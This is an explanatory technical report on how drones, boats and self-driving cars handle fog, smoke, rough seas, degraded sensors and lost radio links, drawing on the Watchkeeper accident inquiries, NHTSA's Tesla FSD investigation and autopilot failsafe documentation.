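The same laboratory, at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, has also tried navigating by sound. In *MilliWatt Ultrasound for Navigation in Visually Degraded Environments on Palm-Sized Aerial Robots*, Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues (2026) fitted a 16 cm drone with two ultrasound sensors and called the system Saranga. Its sound waves are about 6 mm long, so fog droplets hardly affect them. The main difficulty is propeller noise, which drowns out the echo from a thin pole only a metre away. The team put a shield between the propellers and the sensors, and trained a neural network to pick out echoes that form a consistent pattern over 0.8 seconds.

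| Indoor conditions | Obstacles | Flights without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial snow | Five boxes | 15 of 20 |
| Fog, with camera visibility under 0.75 m | Boxes | 18 of 20 |
| Near darkness (0.2 lux) | Three fabric tunnels stood on end | 20 of 20 |
| Snow, fog and low light together | Poles, boxes and a cylinder at various angles | 16 of 22 |

The snow and darkness tests used different obstacles, so the drone's lower scores in snow may not mean that snow is harder for it than darkness. Boxes can deflect sound away from the drone, and Velmurugan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to this, having found no measurable effect from snow or fog. Their explanation is plausible, since only about 70% of flights succeeded on another cluttered indoor course with no snow or fog. Flying the snow course again in clear air would settle the question. The three-flight difference between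 snow and fog could easily be chance. The snow also came from a machine, and wet snow freezing onto a sensor might affect it differently.

In a bench test with an obstacle 1 m away, lidar lost accuracy in fog and a depth camera failed altogether. Ultrasound detected everything, including glass and a thin plastic film that radar missed.

In three forests, between 77% and 91% of flights succeeded. Thin branches returned weak echoes, and wind sometimes blew the drone back into a tree it had just avoided. Speed also matters because the sensors reach only about 1.7 m. On a sparse indoor course, every flight succeeded at 1 m/s, but only 73% did at 2 m/s. Extending the range is difficult because an obstacle's echo is about fifty times weaker at 2 m than at 0.5 m.

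### Heavy seas

Rough water moves the sensors, clutters the scene and makes the vehicle harder to steer, all at once.

Waves make a boat pitch (bow up and down) and roll (side to side). In simulations with *ASVLite* (2020), which its developers checked against a 32 cm model boat in a wave tank, pitch was worst when the boat headed into the waves and roll was worst when they came from the side. Both motions first grew and then shrank as the waves got higher, because higher waves are also longer and less steep. A small boat may therefore have a rougher ride in short, steep waves than in a much higher ocean swell, so a wave-height limit alone does not describe what it can handle.

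When a boat pitches by 5 degrees, a sensor fixed to it points about 9 m higher or lower at a distance of 100 m. Radars designed for cars have a beam that is narrow vertically, so on a pitching boat the beam can repeatedly pass over and under a buoy.

Pitch also affects distance estimates. Software can estimate a boat's distance by measuring how far below the horizon it appears in a camera image. From 3 m above the water, a boat 200 m away appears less than one degree below the horizon. If the software places the horizon half a degree too high or too low, the estimate becomes about 125 m or 480 m, respectively. Fog, spray or a high wave can hide the horizon completely. *Sea–Sky Line and Its Nearby Ships Detection* reports a method that uses a ship's motion sensors to predict where the horizon should appear in the image. Its precision was 99.67% for locating the horizon but 68.5% for detecting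 nearby ships, so nearly a third of its ship detections were wrong.

Mapping software also has trouble at sea because it usually works out the sensor's movement by tracking points that stay still, such as the corners of buildings. *Real-Time Stereo-Based Ocean Surface Mapping for Robotic Floating Platforms* notes that a view of open water may contain no such points.

Spray scatters laser light much as fog does, and drops that land on a lens or sensor window can remain after the spray has passed. *Wireless Local Area Network Link Sharing in Unmanned Surface Vehicle Control Scenarios* lists spray, fog and rain among the conditions that impair lidar on uncrewed boats. Clear water often returns no lidar echo because the light passes into it. Floating algae and the churned water behind a propeller do return echoes, and *Application of Laser Systems for Detection and Ranging* warns that software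 cannot easily filter these out, since some might come from rocks.

Radar gets through spray more easily, but waves also reflect its signals. These reflections, called sea clutter, can hide small boats, whose own echoes are weak. Radar can separate objects by speed using the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency when an object moves towards or away from the antenna. But waves move too, and when a small boat's Doppler shift overlaps with theirs, detecting the boat becomes impractical, according to *Role and Integration of Image Processing Systems in Maritime Target Tracking* (2022). Turning up the radar's clutter filter may not help, because the filter can remove the boat's echo as well.

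A small boat can also disappear behind a wave. *DA-NBV* (2026), a simulation of drones photographing ships, treats a target as hidden if the water rises above the straight line from camera to target at any sampled point. The same rule works for a camera on a boat's mast. Suppose the camera is 3 m above the average water level, and 100 m away a kayaker who reaches 1 m above the water is at the bottom of a trough 1 m deep. The line of sight is only 0.6 m above the average level at 80 m from the camera, so a crest 1 m high there hides the kayaker. Waves of this length pass about every five seconds, so the kayaker keeps appearing and vanishing. Software that waits for several detections in a row before reporting an object might never report this one.

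#### Figures by sea state

Sailors and engineers grade the roughness of the sea on a scale from 0 (calm) to 9. Most figures relating sensor performance to this scale, or to wave height, come from altered images and simulations.

In camera images, waves create a patchy background of bright and dark slopes and white foam. *Vessel detection and classification from spaceborne optical images*, a survey of satellite methods, found that software suited to calm water can give drastically different results on a rough sea, especially for small vessels. *SafeSea* (2023) tested this by editing photographs so that boats appeared on rougher water. A standard detector became less accurate from sea state 1 to sea state 4. Some of that drop may come from the editing, which preserved large objects better than small ones. The number of images at each sea state was also very uneven, with 2,087 at sea state 1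 and 45,066 at sea state 3.

The Japanese manufacturer JRC gives users of one of its marine radars a table in which the chance of detecting a target drops from 80% to under 50% as the sea gets rougher. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026) reports that an autonomous ship's estimate of another vessel's position was uncertain by about 0.1 m in its ideal conditions, with 0.5 m waves and no rain, and by about 60 m with 1.5 m waves and extremely heavy rain. The uncertainty in speed grew from 0.02 to about 15 metres per second, which is faster than most cargo ships sail, so the ship could hardly tell whether the other vessel was approaching. The estimates improved as the vessels drew closer, but by then the ship had less time to use them.

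The simulation increased waves and rain together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Its "severe" waves are only a moderate sea on the standard scale. Testing the same boat and sensors in a range of real sea states would give better evidence.

#### Steering

Even a boat with perfect sensors may be unable to do what its software has planned. A rudder steers by deflecting the water that flows past it, and its force depends roughly on the square of the water's speed. In 2 m waves that pass every five seconds, water at a crest moves forward at about 1.2 metres per second. If the waves come from behind a boat travelling at 4 metres per second, the flow past the rudder on each crest drops to 2.8 metres per second, and the rudder loses about half its force. A rudder directly behind a turning propeller loses less, unless the propeller comes out of the water. The wave also pushes the stern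 sideways, so the boat needs extra steering while the rudder is weakened. Software that plans an avoidance turn from the boat's calm-water performance may therefore start the turn too late.

### Why adding sensors helps less than expected

The smoke tests show that fitting several kinds of sensor can help, but the benefit depends on whether the sensors fail at different times.

| Sensor | Smoke and fog | Darkness | Heavy seas |
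|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Loses contrast | Noise and motion blur | Motion, spray, glare, lost horizon |
| Thermal camera | Often works in smoke, less well in thick fog | Little effect | Motion, spray |
| Lidar | Weak echoes and false obstacles | Little effect | Motion, spray, few echoes from water |
| Radar | Little effect | Little effect | Motion, clutter |
| Ultrasound | Little effect at short range | Little effect | Range too short for most uses |

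Suppose that thick smoke is present 5% of the time, and that a camera and a lidar each fail 90% of the time in smoke and 1% of the time otherwise. Each then fails about 5.5% of the time overall. An engineer who treats the failures as independent would calculate a 0.3% chance that both fail at once. The actual chance is about 4%, nearly fourteen times higher, because the same smoke affects both. Heavy seas leave even fewer alternatives, since every sensor bolted to the hull moves with it.

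Averaging the measurements has a similar limit. If four sensors have independent errors of the same size, averaging them halves the error. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging reduces the error by only about a fifth, and no number of similar sensors can reduce it by more than about 30%.

*Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a wheeled robot, carrying one lidar and several radars, in a tunnel with no smoke, mild smoke and dense smoke. The robot's software estimates its position from all the sensors together, then again with each one left out, and uses the differences to find and exclude a sensor that has gone wrong. It combines the remaining estimates as if their errors were uncorrelated, but they all depend on the same motion sensor, which the software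 does not check, and several radars may pick up misleading reflections from the same tunnel walls. The robot kept track of its position in smoke, but the main figure given for the method's advantage, a 27% smaller error than a conventional way of combining the sensor data, comes from the run without smoke.

Conditions can also combine so that the remedy for one makes another worse. A drone can carry a lamp to see in the dark, but in fog or dust the lamp lights up the particles in front of the camera and fills the image with glare. The same problem arises in a burning building after a power cut, where it is both dark and smoky.

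An extra sensor can increase error if the software always uses it. Qian and colleagues also tested their methods on a recording from a snowy road, where lidar still worked well, with an error of 2.8 m. Radar alone gave an error of 11 m, and combining the two all the time gave 11.5 m because the poorer radar data degraded the lidar's estimate. Their switching method kept the error at 2.8 m by using radar only when the lidar scan contained too few distinctive features. This method works as long as the software can detect when lidar data are bad.

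## Why can a system fail to notice that its own data have gone bad?

Degradation detection is how a system judges whether its own sensing has become unreliable. It is easy when a sensor fails completely, because a simple timer can detect that the data have stopped. It is much harder when a degraded sensor keeps sending data on time, in the right format and with believable values.

### How bad data can look normal

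Most aircraft measure airspeed with a pitot tube, which points forwards so that the oncoming air builds up pressure inside it. The flight computer subtracts the pressure of the surrounding air (static pressure) from the pressure in the tube (total pressure). The difference, called dynamic pressure, equals ½ρ*V*², where ρ is the air density and *V* is the airspeed, so the computer can work out *V*.

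If water plugs the pitot tube, the air behind the plug keeps its pressure. At first the airspeed reading stays near its last correct value instead of dropping to zero. It then changes with height rather than speed, because static pressure falls as the aircraft climbs. Suppose the tube blocks at 60 knots and 3,300 feet. The computer will calculate about 75 knots at 3,400 feet and about 39 knots at 3,200 feet, whatever the real speed. A small drone could fly at any of these speeds, so a test that rejects only impossible values would accept them all.

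A second tube helps if it stays clear when the first one blocks. But both tubes fly through the same cloud, so they may block together and give readings that agree but are wrong.

Software trained on examples can also assign high confidence to its answer when an input is unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a neural network has to label part of a camera image as car, pedestrian or empty road. It calculates a score *z* for each label and typically converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, dividing exp(*z*) for each label by the total for all three. If a patch of thick dust scores 1 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 6 for empty road, the network's output is "empty road" with 99% confidence. Such scores are possible because a smooth grey patch looks more like bare tarmac than like a car. The 99% is only a comparison between the three labels, none of which means "cannot see". Engineers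 can add a label for obscured images, but the network may recognise only the kinds of dust and glare in its training data.

### Ways of checking the data

The most direct check is to compare sensors that measure the same thing. With three independent sensors, software can reject one that disagrees with the other two. With only two, it can detect a disagreement but can't identify the faulty sensor.

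Software can also test whether a reading is physically plausible. The simplest tests reject values that are out of range or change too quickly. A better test compares the reading with an estimate from other data, for example by estimating airspeed from engine power and the angle of the nose. Such estimates are never exact, so the software has to allow some tolerance, and a slowly growing error can stay within it for a long time.

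Software can measure a camera's image quality using properties such as contrast, sharpness or the share of pixels that are completely white. These measures are quick to calculate, but a clear view of a white lorry can score much like fog. A measure taken over the whole image may also miss a small patch of glare. In an image of 1,280 by 960 pixels that covers 50 degrees from side to side, a pedestrian 60 m away takes up about 0.04% of the pixels, so glare could hide the pedestrian and hardly change the average contrast. Qian and colleagues' robot relied on a comparable measure for lidar, but the evidence that it works comes from only two recordings.

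An out-of-distribution score estimates how far an input is from the data a network was trained on. One method compares the network's internal response to a new image with its responses to the training images. Another trains several networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Both could help with the dust, but unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of bad data. A sharp picture of an elephant crossing the road would get a high score, while a clear view of the road from a frozen camera would get a low one. Networks trained on the same images may also make the same mistake, leaving no disagreement to detect.

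Researchers often test these scores by mixing two sets of images and measuring how well the score separates them. Separating two sets is easier than deciding when gradually thickening fog on a familiar road has become too thick. Detection rates from vehicles in ordinary use would be better evidence, but manufacturers rarely publish them, so accident investigations provide much of what is known about failures in the field.

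### The loss of WK042

The British Army's Watchkeeper drone had cross-checks and a plausibility test for its airspeed. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2018) explains how one of the drones crashed despite these checks.

WK042 had two pitot tubes of different designs, one on the nose and one on the left side of the fuselage. Each tube fed two measuring units, so the flight computer received four readings of total pressure from only two tubes. The computer compared the readings with each other and with an estimate based on the throttle, engine speed, angle of the nose and air density. It rejected readings that differed too much and averaged the rest. If it rejected all four, the drone flew on their average anyway, because the software used the estimate only to check the readings, not to replace them.

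On 3 February 2017 a Thales crew launched the drone from West Wales Airport at 10:07 to test its ice protection system, which meant looking for cloud in freezing air. At 10:39 a caution came on because the computer had rejected at least one pressure reading. It cleared within 14 seconds. The second pilot correctly read out the instruction to land as soon as possible, but the commander carried on with the trial because the caution had not stayed on.

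The drone reached 8,800 feet, where the wind was at the permitted limit, and the crew started down through cloud, sleet and rain. The airspeed data became unreliable after 10:56. The panel judged it very likely that both raindrops and condensation had blocked the tubes used to measure airspeed. The tubes were heated unevenly, so water that evaporated in the warm part may have condensed again further back.

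From 11:05 the drone pitched up and down in cycles that averaged 27 seconds. The panel's explanation is a feedback loop:

1. The calculated airspeed was too high, so the software reduced engine power and raised the nose.
2. The drone climbed and the static pressure fell, which made the false airspeed higher still.
3. A blockage cleared for a moment, or the computer rejected a reading, and the calculated airspeed suddenly dropped.
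4. The software increased power and lowered the nose, and the cycle began again.

Watchkeeper has a function meant to prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. It opens the throttle fully when that angle gets too steep or the calculated airspeed gets too close to the stalling speed. The function activated more than 30 times, sometimes unnecessarily. In the final cycle, the drone's real airspeed fell below its stalling speed of 43 knots, but the calculated airspeed was much higher and the function did not activate. The drone stalled at 11:15, its left wing dropped by more than 70 degrees, and it fell into the sea from about 2,500 feet. A runtime monitor that relied on the same calculated airspeed would have failed in the same way.

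By then the crew could do nothing. A pilot with an unreliable airspeed reading can usually keep an aircraft safe by holding it level at a known power setting, but Watchkeeper's crew cannot fly their aircraft manually.

The false airspeed also corrupted other data. The computer used it to calculate the wind, which it recorded as swinging through more than 70 degrees and rising from 37 to 53 knots within 27 seconds. The design companies at first concluded that a gust might have damaged the tail. The Met Office's reconstruction of the weather did not support this, so the panel examined the airspeed and found that the recorded speed had increased while the nose was rising and the engine was slowing, which was physically impossible. The panel then reconstructed the real speed from satellite positions and weather radar. It could examine the whole flight, which is easier than catching an error within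 seconds, but the drone already had the readings that first revealed this one.

#### What the inquiry found

The panel named the stall, brought on by inaccurate airspeed, as the causal factor. It listed eight contributory factors:

- the long flight in cloud and rain
- the blockages
- the logic for rejecting readings
- the design of the airspeed system
- the conduct and supervision of the trial
- weather limits that may have overestimated the drone
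- the decision to continue after the first caution
- poor analysis of earlier flights

Searchers recovered only fragments of the drone, so some uncertainty remains. The panel thought the left tail surface had very likely jammed or been damaged in the last few minutes, and could not rule out that this contributed to the loss of control.

On an earlier flight, in July 2012, one tube had blocked and made the aircraft pitch up and down, and the panel found no sign that the software had rejected the bad readings. The designers later changed the rejection criteria. On another flight, in January 2016, the software rejected some bad readings and kept the airspeed from becoming wildly wrong, but it also accepted some that met the published criteria for rejection. The software contained further conditions that Thales didn't know about, because another company, Elbit Systems, had designed that part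 of the aircraft. Engineers had analysed both flights at the time, but they had looked for bad readings that the software rejected, not for those it accepted.

The designers had also decided against fitting water traps, partly because they believed both tubes were very unlikely to block at once. The panel found no evidence that anyone had calculated the probability.

The authority's director general, who had ordered the inquiry, agreed with its findings. He noted that WK042 had been within all its permitted weather limits. The permit warned against flying in rain of 8 mm per hour, and the recorded rain never exceeded 5 mm per hour. He concluded that Watchkeeper "did not have a robust means for determining airspeed" across the conditions it was meant to fly in. He also criticised the Ministry of Defence and its contractors for not fully understanding how the aircraft worked.

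The panel found a similar weakness in the sensors meant to warn of ice. The drone should report possible icing when the temperature is below 2°C and the humidity reaches 95%. But at 0°C the humidity sensor can be wrong by 4.7 percentage points, so it might show 94.3% in a cloud at 99%. WK042 never reported icing conditions, although the panel thought it had probably flown through them. Ice did not cause this crash, but the panel warned that the sensor could contribute to a future one.

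### Landings that had not happened

In two earlier accidents, Watchkeeper's software registered a landing while the aircraft was still in the air, the reverse of the error that started the WK050 accident. WK031 crashed at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014, according to the publication page for the *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016). WK006 crashed at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire on 2 November 2015. The terms of reference in the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) required investigators to look for similarities between the two accidents.

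According to The Register's account of the findings, the Watchkeeper drone has no switch on its wheels to confirm a landing, because Thales expected rough airstrips to break one. WK006 was coming in to land through very low cloud, in which its two laser altimeters tended to give false warnings that the ground was close. The crew's reference cards therefore told them to switch off one of the altitude checks. The drone still aborted two landings automatically, so the crew engaged the "master override", which prevents automatic aborts.

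On the third approach, both altimeters picked up reflections from the cloud and gave a height of less than 1 m. The drone was above its planned path and pitched down, and the software classified the resulting acceleration as a touchdown followed by a bounce. Normally it would have waited a few seconds for another contact and then climbed away. With the override on, it continued the approach, and when the acceleration settled, it registered the drone as on the ground. It then lowered the nose to put weight on the front wheel, and the drone hit the runway at 35 degrees.

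The Register says this began at 22 feet in one place and at 325 feet in another. The higher figure is more likely, since the lasers were reflecting off cloud and the cloud base was at about 100 feet.

The same cloud caused false readings in both laser altimeters, so comparing them with each other could not have revealed the error. Comparing them with the height from air pressure or satellite navigation might have revealed it, but the software did not do this when it began using the lasers. Thales had restricted landings in cloud at its own test site since 2013 but had not told the Army operators at Boscombe Down.

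The crew of WK031 had used the same override to land before a storm arrived. Investigators later reproduced that accident by running the real flight software on a simulation rig. The Defence Safety Authority's WK042 panel thought earlier tests of this kind, with different sensor inputs, failures and overrides, might have exposed the flaw before either crash.

### Missed failures and false alerts

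The crew of WK006 switched off a check because it gave too many false warnings. Any detector has to balance false warnings against missed failures, which is especially difficult when failures are rare.

In an invented example, a car drives for 10,000 minutes, and fog or glare impairs its cameras in 100 of them. Its impairment detector catches 90% of the impaired minutes and wrongly alerts in 2% of the 9,900 normal ones. It therefore gives 90 correct alerts and 198 false ones, and misses 10 impaired minutes. More than two-thirds of its alerts are false, even though it wrongly alerts in only 2% of normal minutes.

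The designers can adjust the threshold at which the detector gives an alert. These figures, also invented, show what might happen:

| Setting | Impaired minutes caught | Impaired minutes missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (catches 99%, wrong in 10% of normal minutes) | 99 | 1 | 990 | 91% |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrong in 2%) | 90 | 10 | 198 | 69% |
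| Strict (catches 60%, wrong in 0.2%) | 60 | 40 | 20 | 25% |

The best setting depends on what the car does after an alert. If it only slows down a little, even 990 false alerts might be acceptable, but 198 could be too many if it stops in traffic or hands control to a startled driver. The share of alerts that are false also depends on how often the weather is bad. If only 10 of the 10,000 minutes were impaired, the detector on its middle setting would give 9 correct alerts and about 200 false ones.

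Counting minutes also leaves out how quickly the detector alerts. A detector could avoid many false alerts by waiting until the image had been poor for three seconds, but at 30 metres per second the car would travel 90 metres in that time. An impaired minute might therefore count as caught even though the alert came too late to be useful.

The Watchkeeper accidents show that crews who receive frequent alerts can get used to waiting for them to clear. In the first hour of WK042's flight, the crew saw 31 cautions about the radio links. The RAF Centre of Aviation Medicine studied the crews' responses in the WK031, WK006 and WK042 accidents and found that they typically waited to see whether an alert would clear. Many did, with no effect on the rest of the flight, so the habit was a natural one. The commander of WK042 responded the same way to the caution at 10:39, which was the first sign of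 a blocked tube.

The reference cards made it harder to judge which alerts were serious. They ran to 265 pages, compared with 80 for the Army's Wildcat helicopter. The instruction for losing some of the pressure readings was to land as soon as possible, but the instruction for losing all four was to manoeuvre gently and check the controls.

### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver has to supervise it and be ready to take over. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating it since October 2024. The summary that opened the investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after cars using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian.

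NHTSA at first described the possible defect as a failure to react properly to poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), its second summary under that title, published in March 2026, narrows this to a failure to detect degraded camera visibility. The number of crashes had risen to nine, including the one death and one crash with an injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

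Tesla introduced its degradation detection system in mid-2021, when it began dropping radar to rely on cameras alone. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but apparently not the other six. "Affected" could mean anything from preventing a crash to giving a slightly earlier alert.

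Nine crashes are too few to show how often the detector fails. Drivers who receive an alert in time don't usually appear in crash reports, and NHTSA has not published how often alerts come in time. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying these crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件*, from the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), describes this as the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall, and gives the number of vehicles covered as about 3.2 million. The March summary still gave an estimate of 2.41 million. The difference may come from a broader definition, since the engineering analysis covers every Tesla made for sale or lease in the United States in which FSD has ever been active.

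To judge the detector, NHTSA then asked Tesla for the number of correct alerts, false alerts and missed detections, the thresholds, and any trade-offs Tesla observed when it tried to reduce false braking (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2 July 2026). NHTSA also asked how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust, which indicates that the detector is a learned model and may have trouble with conditions it has rarely encountered. It asked why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

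On the same day, NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). A false alarm about an obstacle is one of several possible causes of such braking. That decision and the FSD investigation suggest that the regulator is more worried about missed detections than false alarms, at least in these cars.

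According to the March summary, Tesla announced in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The letter also quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who posted that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Direct photon-counting works from the camera's raw data, so it may well recover detail that normal image processing discards, but it cannot restore light that fog has already scattered.

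Musk has also argued that conflicting data from several kinds of sensor are more dangerous than relying on one kind. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), which reports his argument, is labelled as AI-generated. Qian and colleagues' snowy-road test gives the argument some support, because always adding radar made the estimate worse. But switching between sensors avoided the problem, so the result doesn't show that a vehicle is better off without radar. A conflict between radar and cameras is also useful evidence that one of them has failed. A car with only cameras has to detect from the images alone when visibility is too poor for them to work.

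Tesla's answers to the July letter were due by 12 August 2026. By early December, there were no reports of a formal reply, a recall or a final finding.

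## What does an uncrewed vehicle do when it loses contact with its operator?

When an uncrewed vehicle loses its radio link, it follows preset instructions and usually can't tell why it lost contact. Its operator can't step in while the link is down, whereas a driver in a Tesla may still be able to brake when the software fails in fog.

### How links fail

Even in clear air, a radio signal loses three-quarters of its power each time the distance doubles. The Earth's curve also limits range, because most uncrewed vehicles use radio waves that travel in nearly straight lines. These waves reach about 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. An operator using a 10 m mast on the shore can reach a drone flying at 100 m up to about 54 km away, but a boat with its antenna 3 m above the water only up to about 20 km away.

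Hills and buildings can cut the link much sooner. In January 2018 a drone in Brixton, London, drifted over a five-storey building in high wind. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) concluded that the building had probably come between the drone and its control unit. The signal can also fade when a drone banks steeply or passes directly over the operator, even at close range, because a simple rod antenna sends most of its power out sideways and almost none from its tips.

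In a crowded frequency band, other transmitters drown out some of the messages. A jammer does this on purpose, and it has an advantage if it is closer to the drone than the operator is. If the jammer is 1 km from the drone and the operator is 10 km away, with equally powerful transmitters, the jammer's signal is 100 times as strong as the operator's when it reaches the drone.

Operators can also lose contact because equipment fails. In August 2017 the crew of a US Predator drone permanently lost contact with it about 90 minutes into a mission. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command responsible for the aircraft, reported that the most likely cause was a failure of the drone's primary control module. Two weeks later another Predator flown from the same base in Nevada lost its satellite link about a minute after a new crew took over, according to Air Force Times' *Predator drone crashed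 after signal loss, report says* (2019). The US Air Force investigation found too little evidence to say whether a mistake in the handover or anything else contributed, and nobody had found the wreckage.

An uncrewed vehicle can barely distinguish between the different causes of lost contact. ArduPilot is free autopilot software that runs on many drones, boats and ground robots. Its *GCS Failsafe* lists triggers including an operator switching off the control station, a drone flying out of range, a radio losing power and a wire coming loose. In every case, the autopilot detects only that messages have stopped arriving. Waiting ten seconds may be enough to restore contact if a building is blocking the signal, but not if a wire has come loose.

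### Commands, video and position

A command link carries instructions to the vehicle and returns its position, speed and warnings to the operator. If only one direction fails, the operator may still be able to monitor the vehicle but not control it, or to control it without seeing what it is doing.

A US Reaper crew lost the downward half of its link with the aircraft while preparing to land. Air Force Times' *Air Force investigation finds Reaper crashed after signal lost* (2018) attributes this to the pilot powering down a modem and to interference from a second Reaper transmitting at high power on the ground. The pilot had also tried to send the aircraft updated emergency instructions, but they never arrived. About a minute later, the crew followed standard procedure and cut the upward half as well, so that the aircraft would carry out its emergency routine. It flew away from the airfield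 and crashed.

An operator can lose video while still being able to send commands. Video can need a thousand times as much capacity as steering commands, so it often breaks up first as a signal weakens. Some systems are also designed to drop video. One drone described in AAIB's *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* (2023) has a main satellite channel for commands, flight data and video, and a backup that carries only commands. An operator on the backup can still direct the aircraft, but without the camera.

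An uncrewed vehicle receives GPS and similar signals directly from satellites, so in principle a drone that loses its link to the operator can still determine its position. However, its fallback may need a position that it never recorded. The AAIB reported such a case from a police search in Oxfordshire in 2021. A pilot was about to lose sight of a small drone and pressed the return-to-home button, but the drone had taken off before it picked up a GPS signal and had no record of its home position. It lost its connection, drifted downwind and landed itself about 5 km away, where searchers found it undamaged the next day.

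The link and the positioning can also fail together. A bridge or a narrow street may block both, and a jammer can cover both sets of frequencies. Satellite signals are very weak at the ground, so jamming them takes little power. Civilian satellite signals are also unencrypted, so someone with a suitable transmitter can imitate them. The US Government Accountability Office's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* warned about this weakness in 2012. In December 2025 the crew of an experimental drone over Salisbury Plain lost command of it during a test flight, while a fault in its navigation module took it across the electronic boundary of its test area. AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J, UAS registration N-A* (2026) reports that the flight ended in a deliberate descent after the drone was confirmed to be over a safe area. The operator has since enabled the drone to switch to other position sources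 and added a clear alert for the pilot when position data look wrong.

### From silence to fallback

Lost-link logic differs between vehicles, but it generally runs as follows.

1. The control station sends a short message, known as a heartbeat, at regular intervals. Each one that arrives restarts a timer on the vehicle.
2. If the heartbeats stop, the vehicle carries on with what it was doing while the timer runs.
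3. Meanwhile the vehicle and the station try any other channels they have, such as a second frequency, a mobile network or a satellite.
4. If nothing gets through before the time-out, the vehicle starts its fallback.
5. When the link returns, the operator regains control, either at once or by taking some deliberate action.

ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), the international standard for larger remotely piloted aircraft, became applicable on 26 November 2026. Under this standard, a working link is in the "nominal" state. An interruption puts the system in a "decision" state, and if the interruption lasts longer than the set decision time, the system enters the "lost" state. A link that delays messages too much or corrupts them also counts as interrupted, because a pilot can't safely fly an aircraft on late or garbled information.

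If the link recovers within the decision time, ICAO lets the system go straight back to normal. After a declared loss, the pilot must act to resume control. Otherwise, control might return while the pilot's hand is resting on a stick or while nobody is looking at the screen.

ArduPilot's software for fixed-wing aircraft follows a similar rule. A hobby pilot who was puzzled by it asked on the project's user forum whether it meant having to "frantically flip a switch" until the aircraft responded. Another user replied that the aircraft keeps flying home until the pilot selects a different mode. However, according to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, if the pilot has moved the mode switch during the outage, the aircraft enters the newly selected mode as soon as the signal returns. A pilot who tries several modes during the outage may therefore find the aircraft entering one of them unexpectedly.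 In a forum post titled *Expected mode after failsafe recovery?*, another hobbyist blames the loss of a new aircraft on the mode it was in after the signal returned. The pilot had relied on the aircraft continuing home, and had liked that rule because it prevented control from returning without warning.

### How long to wait

A vehicle with a short time-out abandons its task for trivial interruptions, while one with a long time-out travels further with nobody in control. Suppose that a drone's link drops 20 times in a flight and that the lengths of the interruptions follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 seconds, so short ones are more common than long ones. The share that outlasts a time-out of *T* seconds is then exp(−*T*/2). The following figures assume that the drone flies at 15 metres per second.

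| Time-out | Fallbacks caused by brief interruptions | Distance flown before a fallback starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | About 9 per flight | 22 m |
| 5 seconds | 1 or 2 per flight | 75 m |
| 20 seconds | About 1 in 1,100 flights | 300 m |

The numbers are invented, and real interruptions are less tidy. A drone behind a hill, for example, stays out of contact until it moves. But the numbers show why one time-out rarely suits every purpose. ArduPilot's fixed-wing software uses two, which Ian's account of the instructions puts at 1.5 and 20 seconds. The first can trigger a mild, reversible response such as circling, and the second sends the aircraft home.

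The delay also matters to other people in the airspace. Fern, Rorie and Shively, in *UAS Contingency Management*, tested this with 12 retired air traffic controllers, who handled simulated traffic in a busy sector near Los Angeles. One aircraft was a drone modelled on the Predator, cruising at 110 knots. In some runs it lost its link and turned back after one minute, by which time it had flown 3.4 km. In others it turned back after eight minutes and 27 km, or kept to its planned route and climbed or descended to its planned altitude. Other runs had no emergency, or had the drone lose oil pressure and land at a nearby base.

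The controllers ranked the drone that kept to its route first, the eight-minute turn second, the one-minute turn third and the emergency landing last. Their performance hardly varied with the drone's behavior, though. Aircraft came too close to each other 0.6 times per run on average, and 0.83 times in runs with the one-minute turn, a difference that could easily be chance. The average was lowest with the emergency landing. Fern and colleagues caution that the controllers were very experienced and used to unusual traffic, and that there were no runs without a drone for comparison. With 12 participants, the experiment might also have missed a real but modest effect. The rankings are still informative, because an aircraft that changes course without warning surprises the controller as well as its pilot. In one report to ASRS, NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety, a drone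 whose data link had failed descended from 20,000 to 19,000 feet without clearance.

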